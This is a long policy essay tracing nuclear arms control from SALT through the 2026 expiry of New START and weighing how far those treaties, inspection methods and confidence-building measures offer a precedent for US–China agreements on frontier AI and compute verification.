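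SALT I did not limit the number of warheads each missile could carry. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could put three warheads on each and have 3,000 without adding a launcher. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, defends arms control but calls the failure to limit multiple-warhead missiles one of its most glaring lapses. Dodge is right that Moscow greatly increased its strategic warheads after 1972, but Washington had deployed multiple warheads first, and SALT I allowed both countries to do so. Much of the build-up therefore resulted from a failure in the agreement's terms rather than from cheating.

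SALT II, signed in 1979, would have required cuts in launchers. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, calculate that it would still have allowed 40 percent more land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 1985, and 50 to 70 percent more warheads in total. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate never approved the treaty, but both sides said they would observe its limits and largely did so until 1986.

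The ABM Treaty mattered more. Wolfsthal thinks it reduced the incentive to build huge numbers of missiles, because each side knew it would never have to overwhelm more than a small defence. It also probably saved the United States billions of dollars. But the world's stock of warheads kept growing for fourteen years after 1972, so the treaty may have slowed the arms race but didn't stop it. The interceptors of the time worked badly, which made them easier to give up.

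The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying it needed defences against countries such as North Korea. Dodge points out that the feared arms race didn't follow, and that the United States and Russia agreed to further cuts in May 2002. Wolfsthal thinks the withdrawal helped end deep reductions in the longer run. Some evidence supports each view, since the May 2002 agreement lowered the number of deployed warheads, but Russia also abandoned START II, a signed treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

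### Missiles destroyed under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Soviet missiles could reach Western European capitals as quickly. Wolfsthal argues that removing them gave leaders more time to check whether a warning of attack was real. He mentions the Able Archer exercise of 1983, which Soviet leaders could have misread as preparation for a real attack.

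By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States 846. Each country could make up to 185 short-notice inspections over thirteen years, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Satellites alone had been enough to verify SALT, but they couldn't show what was inside a sealed missile canister.

The treaty grew out of a total ban that President Reagan proposed in 1981. Perkovich writes that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who disliked arms control, persuaded Reagan to propose it, partly to win support in Congress for new weapons by appearing to want a deal. Six years later, Mikhail Gorbachev surprised Washington by accepting it.

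The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Downs and colleagues put the cuts at about 30 percent of these missiles and bombers and 40 percent of the warheads. The real number of warheads was higher, because the treaty counted some bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could. Inspectors visited missile bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles. Both sides met the limits by the end of 2001, and the treaty expired in 2009.

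START also helped with a problem its negotiators hadn't expected. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing and left long-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. All three joined START and promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states, and by the end of 1996 they had sent their warheads to Russia. They might have given up the weapons without START, but the treaty already had limits and inspection rules, so nobody had to invent them during a crisis.

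Many of the reductions of the 1990s happened outside any treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev made similar promises about a week later. Moscow's response contradicts Dodge's claim that America's adversaries never reciprocated its unilateral reductions. The episode also supports the case for inspections, because Washington later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises but couldn't check whether it had. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia still has about 1,800 short-range warheads.

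### New START

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and own up to 800 launchers and bombers in all. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve that it could deploy quickly.

The two governments exchanged data twice a year, and each could make 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Inspectors had made 328 visits by March 2020, when both countries stopped inspections because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The first data exchange showed that Russia was already below two of the three ceilings, with 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers. The United States had 1,800 and 882, so it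 had to make larger cuts.

Presidents Biden and Putin extended New START for five years in 2021. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation because of American support for Ukraine and stopped the data exchanges. The Federation of American Scientists notes that American officials still saw no large-scale breach of the limits. They thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but they couldn't be certain without inspectors.

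In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. "If it expires, it expires," he told the New York Times, as quoted by NTI, a nuclear security organisation. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) had warned that this would leave the two countries, for the first time since the early 1970s, with neither binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces nor talks on new ones.

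*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that six days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. American officials want a new treaty that covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to negotiate until Russia and the United States cut their arsenals. It has about 620 warheads, while Russia has about 5,420 and the United States about 5,042, including retired ones awaiting dismantling.

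The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could put nuclear weapons on its bombers within days or weeks and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries filled every available space, their deployed forces could nearly double, though this is very unlikely.

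The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the meeting a missed opportunity. The association campaigns for arms control and is hard to satisfy, but it is right that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks, according to *Рябков* (2026) from RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

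### How long agreements took

| Agreement | Talks | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 1958–63 | No tests except underground | In force |
| NPT | 1965–68 | No nuclear weapons for states outside the recognised five | In force, but North Korea left |
| ABM Treaty | 1969–72 | Two missile defence sites each, later one | The United States left in 2002 |
| SALT I | 1969–72 | Freeze on land-based launchers | Expired in 1977 |
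| SALT II | 1972–79 | 2,400 missiles and bombers each, then 2,250 | Never took effect |
| INF Treaty | 1980–87 | No ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | The United States left in 2019 |
| START | 1982–91 | 6,000 warheads each | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1994–96 | No tests | Has not taken effect |
| New START | 2009–10 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Expired in 2026 |

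Some of these agreements took longer to negotiate or bring into force than their dates suggest. Diplomats discussed a complete test ban for almost forty years, and START came into force three years after it was signed. Politics caused many of the delays. Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and didn't return to negotiations until 1985.

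New START took only about a year because negotiators could adapt START's definitions and inspection procedures, and many of the people who had used them were still in government. A successor would be harder to produce quickly. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Washington has cut funding in the offices that would prepare a new treaty, and it doubts that any of the three powers will soon admit the others' inspectors.

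### Who broke the agreements

Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them, sometimes when the other side was complying.

One of the two best-known Soviet and Russian arms control violations was a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand near a country's borders and face outwards, because a large inland radar might help guide a nationwide missile defence. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, but American officials called it a violation and refused to complete START until the matter was settled. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

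Egel and Vaynman stress that the dispute didn't stop other agreements. The two sides completed the INF Treaty and negotiated much of START while the radar was still standing. Washington also complained about Soviet compliance with SALT II, saying among other things that Moscow had encrypted missile test data needed to check it. Moscow made accusations too, including that American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the ABM Treaty.

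The second case ended the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, at a range the treaty banned. Russia eventually admitted that the missile existed but said its range was just under the treaty's 500-kilometre lower limit. It also accused the United States of installing missile defence launchers in Europe that could fire banned missiles. America's NATO allies accepted its finding. Five years of complaints and some sanctions failed to make Russia give up the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

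American intelligence detected both violations, so detection can't explain the difference. The radar was expensive, unfinished and of limited use without a large missile defence, and Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington. The 9M729 was a working weapon that Russia wanted to keep. Perkovich suggests Russia may also have felt that the military balance had turned against it since 1987. China and other nearby countries could build missiles that the treaty banned Russia from having.

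In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked what a government would do after it had detected a violation. Washington could respond in 1983 by withholding a treaty that Moscow badly wanted, but by 2014 it had much less to offer Moscow or threaten it with.

It is less clear how much states gained by cheating. *Great strategic debate*, a Cold War study from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, found that cheating had brought no significant advantages. But the agency existed to promote arms control, and one of its examples was the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors and was being secretly violated by the Soviet Union. The finding is better supported for nuclear weapons. Wolfsthal argues that the United States usually detected Russian breaches early enough to deny Moscow a clear military advantage.

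Other agreements had a good record. Neither superpower resumed atmospheric testing, both stopped adding land-based launchers under SALT I, and both destroyed the missiles they had declared under the INF Treaty. As late as 2020, Wolfsthal described Russia as fully compliant with New START. Russia, however, questioned whether the United States had permanently converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers to non-nuclear use, as the treaty required.

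### Why good compliance can mislead

On one reading, this record shows that enemies can agree to limits and mostly keep them. Wolfsthal thinks the agreements held back the arms race and gave each government confidence that the other didn't intend to start a nuclear war. He also gives some credit to military decisions and luck.

Dodge sees the same history as a century of American self-deception. In her view, the United States honours even the spirit of its treaties, while its adversaries ignore the parts they find inconvenient and use the rest to block American programmes that threaten them. A related criticism is that treaties mostly recorded what both governments wanted anyway. Perkovich quotes Stuart Symington, a senator and former air force secretary, who complained in 1972 that the administration was using the SALT talks to push Congress to spend more on arms.

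A high rate of compliance doesn't show which of these readings is right. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. The orchestras in her district have lost most of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes than those in a district that kept them. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect to break.

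Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A treaty that limits a country to 1,550 deployed warheads reduces its deployment by 450 if it would otherwise have deployed 2,000. If the country would have deployed only 1,500 anyway, the treaty makes no difference, even though the country complies fully.

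Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The numbers depend on the model, but the principle could apply to missiles too. Downs and colleagues note that the naval treaty of 1922, which arms control scholars consider the most ambitious of its time, also had the most trouble with compliance.

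By this standard SALT I and SALT II were shallow. Downs and colleagues quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who found a "remarkable compatibility" between the limits in SALT II and what both sides already planned to build. New START was shallow for Russia, at least at first, and somewhat deeper for the United States. The INF Treaty and START were deeper, since both countries destroyed weapons they had recently paid for. But Downs and colleagues hesitate to give the treaties full credit, because the Soviet political system that had built those weapons was changing and soon disappeared.

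### Evidence that could separate the two readings

No treaty covered most short-range nuclear weapons, yet their numbers fell steeply in the 1990s, as did those of the long-range weapons under START. This suggests that the end of the Cold War caused much of the reduction, which fits Colin Gray's view that arms control becomes easy once hostility ends. But American officials now complain more about Russia's short-range weapons, which nobody inspected, than about any other part of its arsenal.

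Governments' plans before negotiations are also evidence, and they make the INF Treaty the hardest case for the sceptics. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was still deploying new missiles in the range the treaty later banned, and NATO was about to deploy its own. If Perkovich is right about the ban's origins, some of the American officials behind it didn't expect to have to carry it out. The treaty reflected a change in what Moscow wanted, but it is difficult to argue that both governments would have destroyed these missiles without it, because neither would have trusted an uninspected promise from the other about weapons that were so easy to move.

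Plans can also mislead, because each government makes them partly in response to the other. Johnson's letter to Kosygin described two countries that would both build more only because each expected the other to do so. If a treaty changes those expectations, both may plan smaller forces, and the treaty will then look shallow because it requires little beyond the plans it helped to change. Russia may have been content with 1,537 warheads in 2011 partly because it knew the American number was about to fall.

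Judging an agreement by its depth also leaves out what a government learns from it. A treaty that removes no warheads can still show each side what the other has, so that neither has to plan for the worst. The Federation of American Scientists expects American and Russian planners to rely more on worst-case guesses now that New START has ended. Critics of arms control rarely put a value on this reassurance, though it is hard to measure. The absence of nuclear war doesn't measure it, because there was also no nuclear war between 1949 and 1963, when both superpowers had the bomb and no treaty limited it.

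The expiry of New START may provide better evidence. The treaty was probably restraining Russia and the United States if both load extra warheads on their missiles soon after losing the limits, and probably restraining them little if they stay near the old limits for several years. SIPRI expects deployments to rise in both countries. However, some American officials want more warheads because of China's build-up, which might have put pressure on the limits even if the treaty had survived. Without inspectors at the missile bases, outsiders may also need some time to find out what happened.

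## How far nuclear agreements are a precedent for AI

Nuclear agreements are a precedent for AI only to the extent that AI shares the features that helped or hindered them. AI shares some of these features, but in other ways it is closer to biological weapons, which governments have banned without inspectors to check compliance.

### Eight features compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on an AI agreement |
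|---|---|---|---|
| Visible infrastructure | Reactors, enrichment plants, silos | Large data centres | Easier |
| Scarce physical input | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Easier, but less so than for nuclear weapons |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity | Much of the economy | Harder |
| Private ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own the models | Harder |
| Speed of change | Slow | Fast | Harder |
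| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy plutonium | Copying costs almost nothing | Much harder |
| Mutual vulnerability | Each superpower could destroy the other | Disputed | Harder, unless both sides fear the same disaster |
| Public stigma | Strong, but mixed with prestige | Weak | Harder for now |

Large data centres are hard to hide, but it is difficult to know what happens inside them. The same was true of nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, quote an American official as saying in 1967 that other countries could often locate a nuclear plant but could rarely tell what it was doing without an inspection. An inspection can reveal more at a nuclear plant than at a data centre, however. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how highly a plant has enriched its uranium, and so tell reactor fuel from bomb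 material. A prohibited computation leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a permitted one.

Chips, like uranium, are a scarce input that few countries can produce. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases the analogy mainly on the idea that tracking this one resource would deal with most of the danger. But chips are harder to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border guards can detect nuclear material, but not chips, by radiation.

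The ease of copying AI models is probably the difference that most weakens the nuclear precedent. Part of a nuclear inspector's job is to account for material. If a plant received 100 kilograms of uranium and can account for only 95, the inspector knows that 5 are missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing, and a government that promised to delete a model could not prove that it had kept no copy. The nuclear precedent is therefore much more useful for controlling how models are made than for controlling finished models. Ideas are even harder to contain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default, as a precedent for controlling research ideas, but AI researchers have already published much of what they know.

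Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and considers AI's civilian value the most important barrier to agreement, because a country that restricted military AI would have to restrict economic AI as well. But civilian value alone doesn't rule out agreement. Vaynman and Volpe point out that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian use.

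Private ownership of AI may also be less of an obstacle to an agreement than it seems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison for three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private ownership, AI's digital nature and its speed of change. A similar problem arose in negotiations over the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, when chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Governments still agreed on a treaty with inspectors.

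The speed of AI progress is harder to design a treaty around. Suppose that researchers halve the computing needed for a given level of capability every year. A cap on computing that took three years to negotiate, as the NPT did, would then allow models that would have needed eight times the permitted computing when the talks began. Dasdan adds that treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons came after armies had used those weapons. Governments that fear an AI catastrophe would have to agree on a treaty before one happened.

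Mutual assured destruction gave the superpowers a reason for restraint, because neither could expect to win by building more. Daley argues that an AI race offers no comparable reason for restraint if the winner might gain a lasting monopoly. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI might make societies vulnerable enough to produce something similar, though he suspects that the nuclear case is unique because a few warheads can do so much damage. Two governments might also want limits because they were vulnerable to the same accident and feared their own AI as well as their rival's. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. That concern is still far from the certainty of destruction that nuclear weapons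 gave their predecessors.

The difference in stigma between AI and nuclear weapons matters less. No AI disaster has shocked the public as Hiroshima did, and Dasdan observes that leading in AI brings a country prestige. But governments limited nuclear weapons even though these also brought prestige.

### Distinguishability and integration

A list like this doesn't show which features matter most. Vaynman and Volpe think two properties of a technology largely determine how hard it is to control, other things being equal. Their theory builds on the transparency-security trade-off.

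Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Observers judge this by what the technology looks like, how similarly the military and civilian versions are developed, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. If distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to catch cheating.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its cost per unit. If integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing will learn about many others, which makes closer monitoring more dangerous for a state to accept.

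| | Niche | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects. Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970. | Modest prospects. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Warships, aircraft, artillery. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects. States need close inspections but can accept them. Production of nuclear material, chemical weapons, biotechnology before 1953. | The "dead zone". Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953. |

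In the dead zone, an agreement needs inspections that are too revealing for states to accept. Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies. Some of these changed category, so there were 29 cases in total.

Missile silos are in the easiest category, but long-range missiles were once harder to control. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on them. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so Washington asked for extensive inspections, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Better satellites also helped, as Coe and Vaynman argue, but a satellite can count silos only if they look different from launch pads.

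Modern biotechnology is at the other extreme. Many biological agents are microscopic, and Daley notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An inspector who visited the plant might learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Governments banned biological weapons, but the treaty has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe count it as the only agreement in the dead zone and consider it badly flawed.

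Their best evidence comes from weapons that destroy satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American space shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused, but struggled to offer a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles, during the same period, so hostility alone can't explain why the satellite talks failed.

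The theory is less certain for borderline cases. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as weapons for specialised military units, with related civilian technologies throughout the economy. Yet they class chemicals as niche and modern biotechnology as highly integrated. If they had put chemicals in the dead zone too, it would contain a treaty with working inspections. They do publish their criteria, so others can check how they classified each technology.

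### The case for putting AI in the dead zone

In a brief 2023 forecast about AI, Vaynman and Volpe expected that inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems to tell military from civilian uses. They expected states to refuse this access because the same algorithms would serve many weapons and products.

Vaynman and Volpe developed the argument in 2025 for the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Governments could accept inspections of nuclear power stations because inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Checking a frontier AI model might expose its algorithms, its training data and how a government uses it, which could damage national security and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for such models, regardless of relations between the governments.

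They also think AI could move other weapons into the dead zone. A warship without a crew doesn't need living quarters, so a navy could fit missile launchers to an AI-guided cargo ship that looked like any other. Armed forces might convert civilian drones in hours instead of months. But Vaynman and Volpe don't consider this inevitable. Governments chose to put missiles in silos to protect them, and this happened to make them easy to count. Governments could also make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by running it on separate hardware. Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to set such standards.

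Their forecast depends on extending the theory beyond the cases they tested. They studied weapons and weapon platforms, and excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, or that are only components, such as microprocessors. They say that including these would have strengthened the evidence for the dead zone, since no agreements limit them. But they admit that states had little to gain from limiting electricity and might gain a great deal from limiting AI.

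### Large training clusters as a possible exception

Daley replies that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical industrial site. It needs power, cooling and networking, and it depends on a supply chain with few producers. He thinks it "sits uneasily between the cases" of missile silos and biotechnology.

The reply is strongest for limits that apply regardless of a model's purpose. Being able to tell military from civilian use matters when an agreement bans the first and permits the second. Daley's example is an agreement to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. An inspector would have to determine how large a run was, which is difficult, but not whether it was military or civilian. However, the rule would also cover valuable civilian work.

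This does not address integration, since the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley accepts that monitors might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Governments could reduce the problem by putting the largest training runs in buildings used for nothing else. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, such a site would be rather like a uranium enrichment plant, which is hard to judge from outside but separate enough from other activities for inspectors to enter.

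*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need equipment that nobody has yet installed on the necessary scale. Large clusters are probably outside the dead zone for now, though finished models are inside it. The exception for clusters may also be temporary. Daley points out that developers can gain new capabilities by giving a model more computing power when they use it, without another large training run.

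Technologies can become easier or harder to control by agreement. Missiles left the difficult categories around 1970, just as satellites entered the dead zone. Governments had agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, while military satellites were still easy to tell from civilian ones, and the agreement survived the change. This is a reason to limit large training runs while they are still visible, though one example can't show that such a limit would last.

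### What scholars take from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear experience. The works cover the first years of the technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

Studies of the early nuclear era mostly produce warnings. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because their rivals would be close behind.

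The Baruch Plan is another warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They contrast it with the NPT, which became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that AI has reached a similar point. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) similarly argues that China won't accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

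Scholars writing about strategy mainly borrow nuclear concepts. Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Those writing about institutions discuss the IAEA more than any other nuclear model, but most also criticise it as a template, citing its difficulty with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement about AI's risks. Many would rather combine parts of several institutions. Scholars of domestic safety are the most optimistic about nuclear precedents. One proposal is that AI developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show that certain risks stay below a set level. This approach carries over fairly easily because a national regulator can compel a company to comply. Rival states have no such regulator above them, so the approach offers little guidance for agreements between them.

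Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps rule out approaches that won't work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defence is fair but sets a low standard. Borrowed concepts can also mislead. The name MAIM, for example, suggests more reliable deterrence than sabotage can offer. Hatz included only works that aimed to draw lessons from nuclear history, so the review can't show how often a neutral observer would find the comparison helpful.

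### Proof that enemies can agree

People who favour AI agreements use the nuclear record as proof that enemies can agree, as a template for institutions and as a source of methods. The first use depends least on AI resembling nuclear weapons, because it only requires an example of rivals limiting important weapons, and the INF Treaty is one. Fujimoto and Benz rely on the nuclear record partly because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers devising limits they could check. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider arms control the exception when states compete over weapons, but they add that states have also cooperated informally, or even tacitly.

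Charles Ferguson credits the whole system of treaties, verification and export controls with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and preventing direct wars between nuclear powers. However, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a conflict between two nuclear powers in May 2025, in which India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan. It is also unclear how much of the peace was due to agreements and how much to fear of the weapons.

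The nuclear precedent is much weaker as a forecast. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", because the conditions that made nuclear limits acceptable may be missing for AI. They may be disappearing for nuclear weapons too. Perry World House doubts that treaties like those of the superpower era can work among three nuclear peers. It sees more promise in agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces, which some governments may find easier to accept. An agreement on frontier AI would at least be simpler in one respect, because it would need to satisfy only two leading countries.

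Dodge and Hochberg also object that a country which keeps a treaty learns less about the banned technology than one which cheats. A country that obeyed a cap on AI might not understand what a rival's larger model could do. This objection is reasonable, and it supports agreements that allow some research above the cap under joint supervision.

### A template for institutions

Nuclear institutions are poor models for AI if copied whole. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on the American chip controls of October 2022. The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that have not satisfied the inspectors, and the agreement would restrict exports of advanced chips on similar grounds.

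A version of the NPT for chips could leave the United States and China unrestricted while keeping frontier AI from other countries, just as the NPT let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. If China were one of the countries that had to prove they could be trusted, it would probably see the agreement as another Baruch Plan. Other governments would also give up more than they did in 1968, because most had no use for a nuclear weapon then, while nearly all want AI now.

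The ban on chemical weapons is a better model than nuclear agreements in some respects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares chips to the precursor chemicals that the ban controls, and describes the ban's inspections as an important precedent. The inspectors already work in a large private industry with trade secrets. But chemical weapons had limited military value, so governments had less to lose by giving them up.

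### A source of method

The techniques of nuclear arms control are the most useful part of the precedent, because negotiators can adopt one without adopting the treaty it came from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows techniques in this way. It cites the hundreds of on-site inspections in the first years of START and the promises in several treaties not to interfere with the other side's satellites. It would require countries to gather most advanced chips at declared sites where inspectors could monitor them.

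Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, with little disruption to the missile bases. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. This is a serious problem for an agreement about what models may do, but a smaller one for an agreement about how many chips a country may connect. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and prepare early.

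Progress in AI makes monitoring more revealing, a complication that nuclear inspectors did not face. Daley expects AI to help analysts find prohibited training runs, but also to infer secrets from the data a country shares to show its compliance. The country may then share less, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads its rival to demand more access. He wants systems that reveal only whether a country has complied and let that country check what the monitors have learned.

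No technique can make governments want limits. The neutron detector was useful because the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to get rid of the SS-20.

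## Common protocols between rivals

Governments that refuse to limit what they build may still agree on common protocols for how to behave towards each other. Diplomats call most such rules confidence-building measures, which make a state's actions easier for its rivals to interpret. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments in both Cold War blocs promised three weeks' notice of any military exercise with more than 25,000 troops. The exercises went ahead, but a neighbour that knew the date was less likely to mistake one for an invasion.

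The agreements on AI that the United States and China have announced so far are all common protocols.

### Talking, declaring, behaving and building

| | What states agree to do | Older example | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Talking** | Warn each other and answer the phone | The 1963 hotline | A channel for AI incidents |
| **Declaring** | Give notice of what they are about to do | Notice of missile launches | Notice of a weapons test or a major new model |
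| **Behaving** | Follow rules when their forces meet or fight | Rules for warships at sea | Human control of weapons |
| **Building** | Design systems to a common standard | Coded locks on nuclear weapons | Shared safety tests, markings on military systems |

A talking protocol mainly helps a government tell an accident from an attack. Suppose that a Chinese AI agent damages an American power network, American officials see a 40 percent chance that Beijing ordered it, and a Chinese official then calls to say it was an accident. If China would make that call 90 percent of the time after a real accident but only 30 percent of the time after a deliberate attack, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to 18 percent. If it would call equally often in both cases, the chance stays at 40 percent. These invented numbers illustrate that a call is useful only if lying is harder than telling the truth.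 The caller therefore needs to offer proof, such as computer logs or evidence that somebody has shut the agent down.

With the same numbers, the chance of a deliberate attack would rise to 82 percent if China stayed silent, because the Americans would have expected a call. A country that joined a channel and then failed to notice its own accident could therefore be in more danger than if the channel had never existed.

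Declarations give rivals advance notice of activities that could alarm or harm them. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, since a test and an attack can look alike in the first minutes. A government could also warn a rival that a model with strong hacking skills is about to be released, so that the rival can fix weaknesses in its software. Such a warning requires more disclosure than a hotline does, because it also reveals how far the developer has progressed.

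The best-known rules of behaviour come from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. Without giving up any ships, the two governments banned simulated attacks, told their ships to keep clear of each other's formations, and had naval officers meet every year to review complaints. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, describes incidents it would have to cover, such as a collision between two countries' drone ships or an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target.

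Common standards require the most of rivals, because they affect how each side designs its systems. In the early 1960s American officials spoke openly about the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviets would fit their own. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so a safer Soviet arsenal was in the American interest. The same argument applies to methods for keeping AI agents under control. But a model that follows instructions reliably is also more useful, so sharing some safety methods would help a rival compete.

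A realist can accept most of these protocols fairly easily. If both sides gain about equally from avoiding an accidental war, Grieco's penalty for unequal gains hardly matters. Being cheated also does little harm. If China ignored an incident channel, the United States would still have all its data centres and submarines. Cheating is more dangerous when a government relies too heavily on the protocol, for instance by standing down its forces because of a false reassurance over the phone.

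### From Kissinger and Allison to Lima

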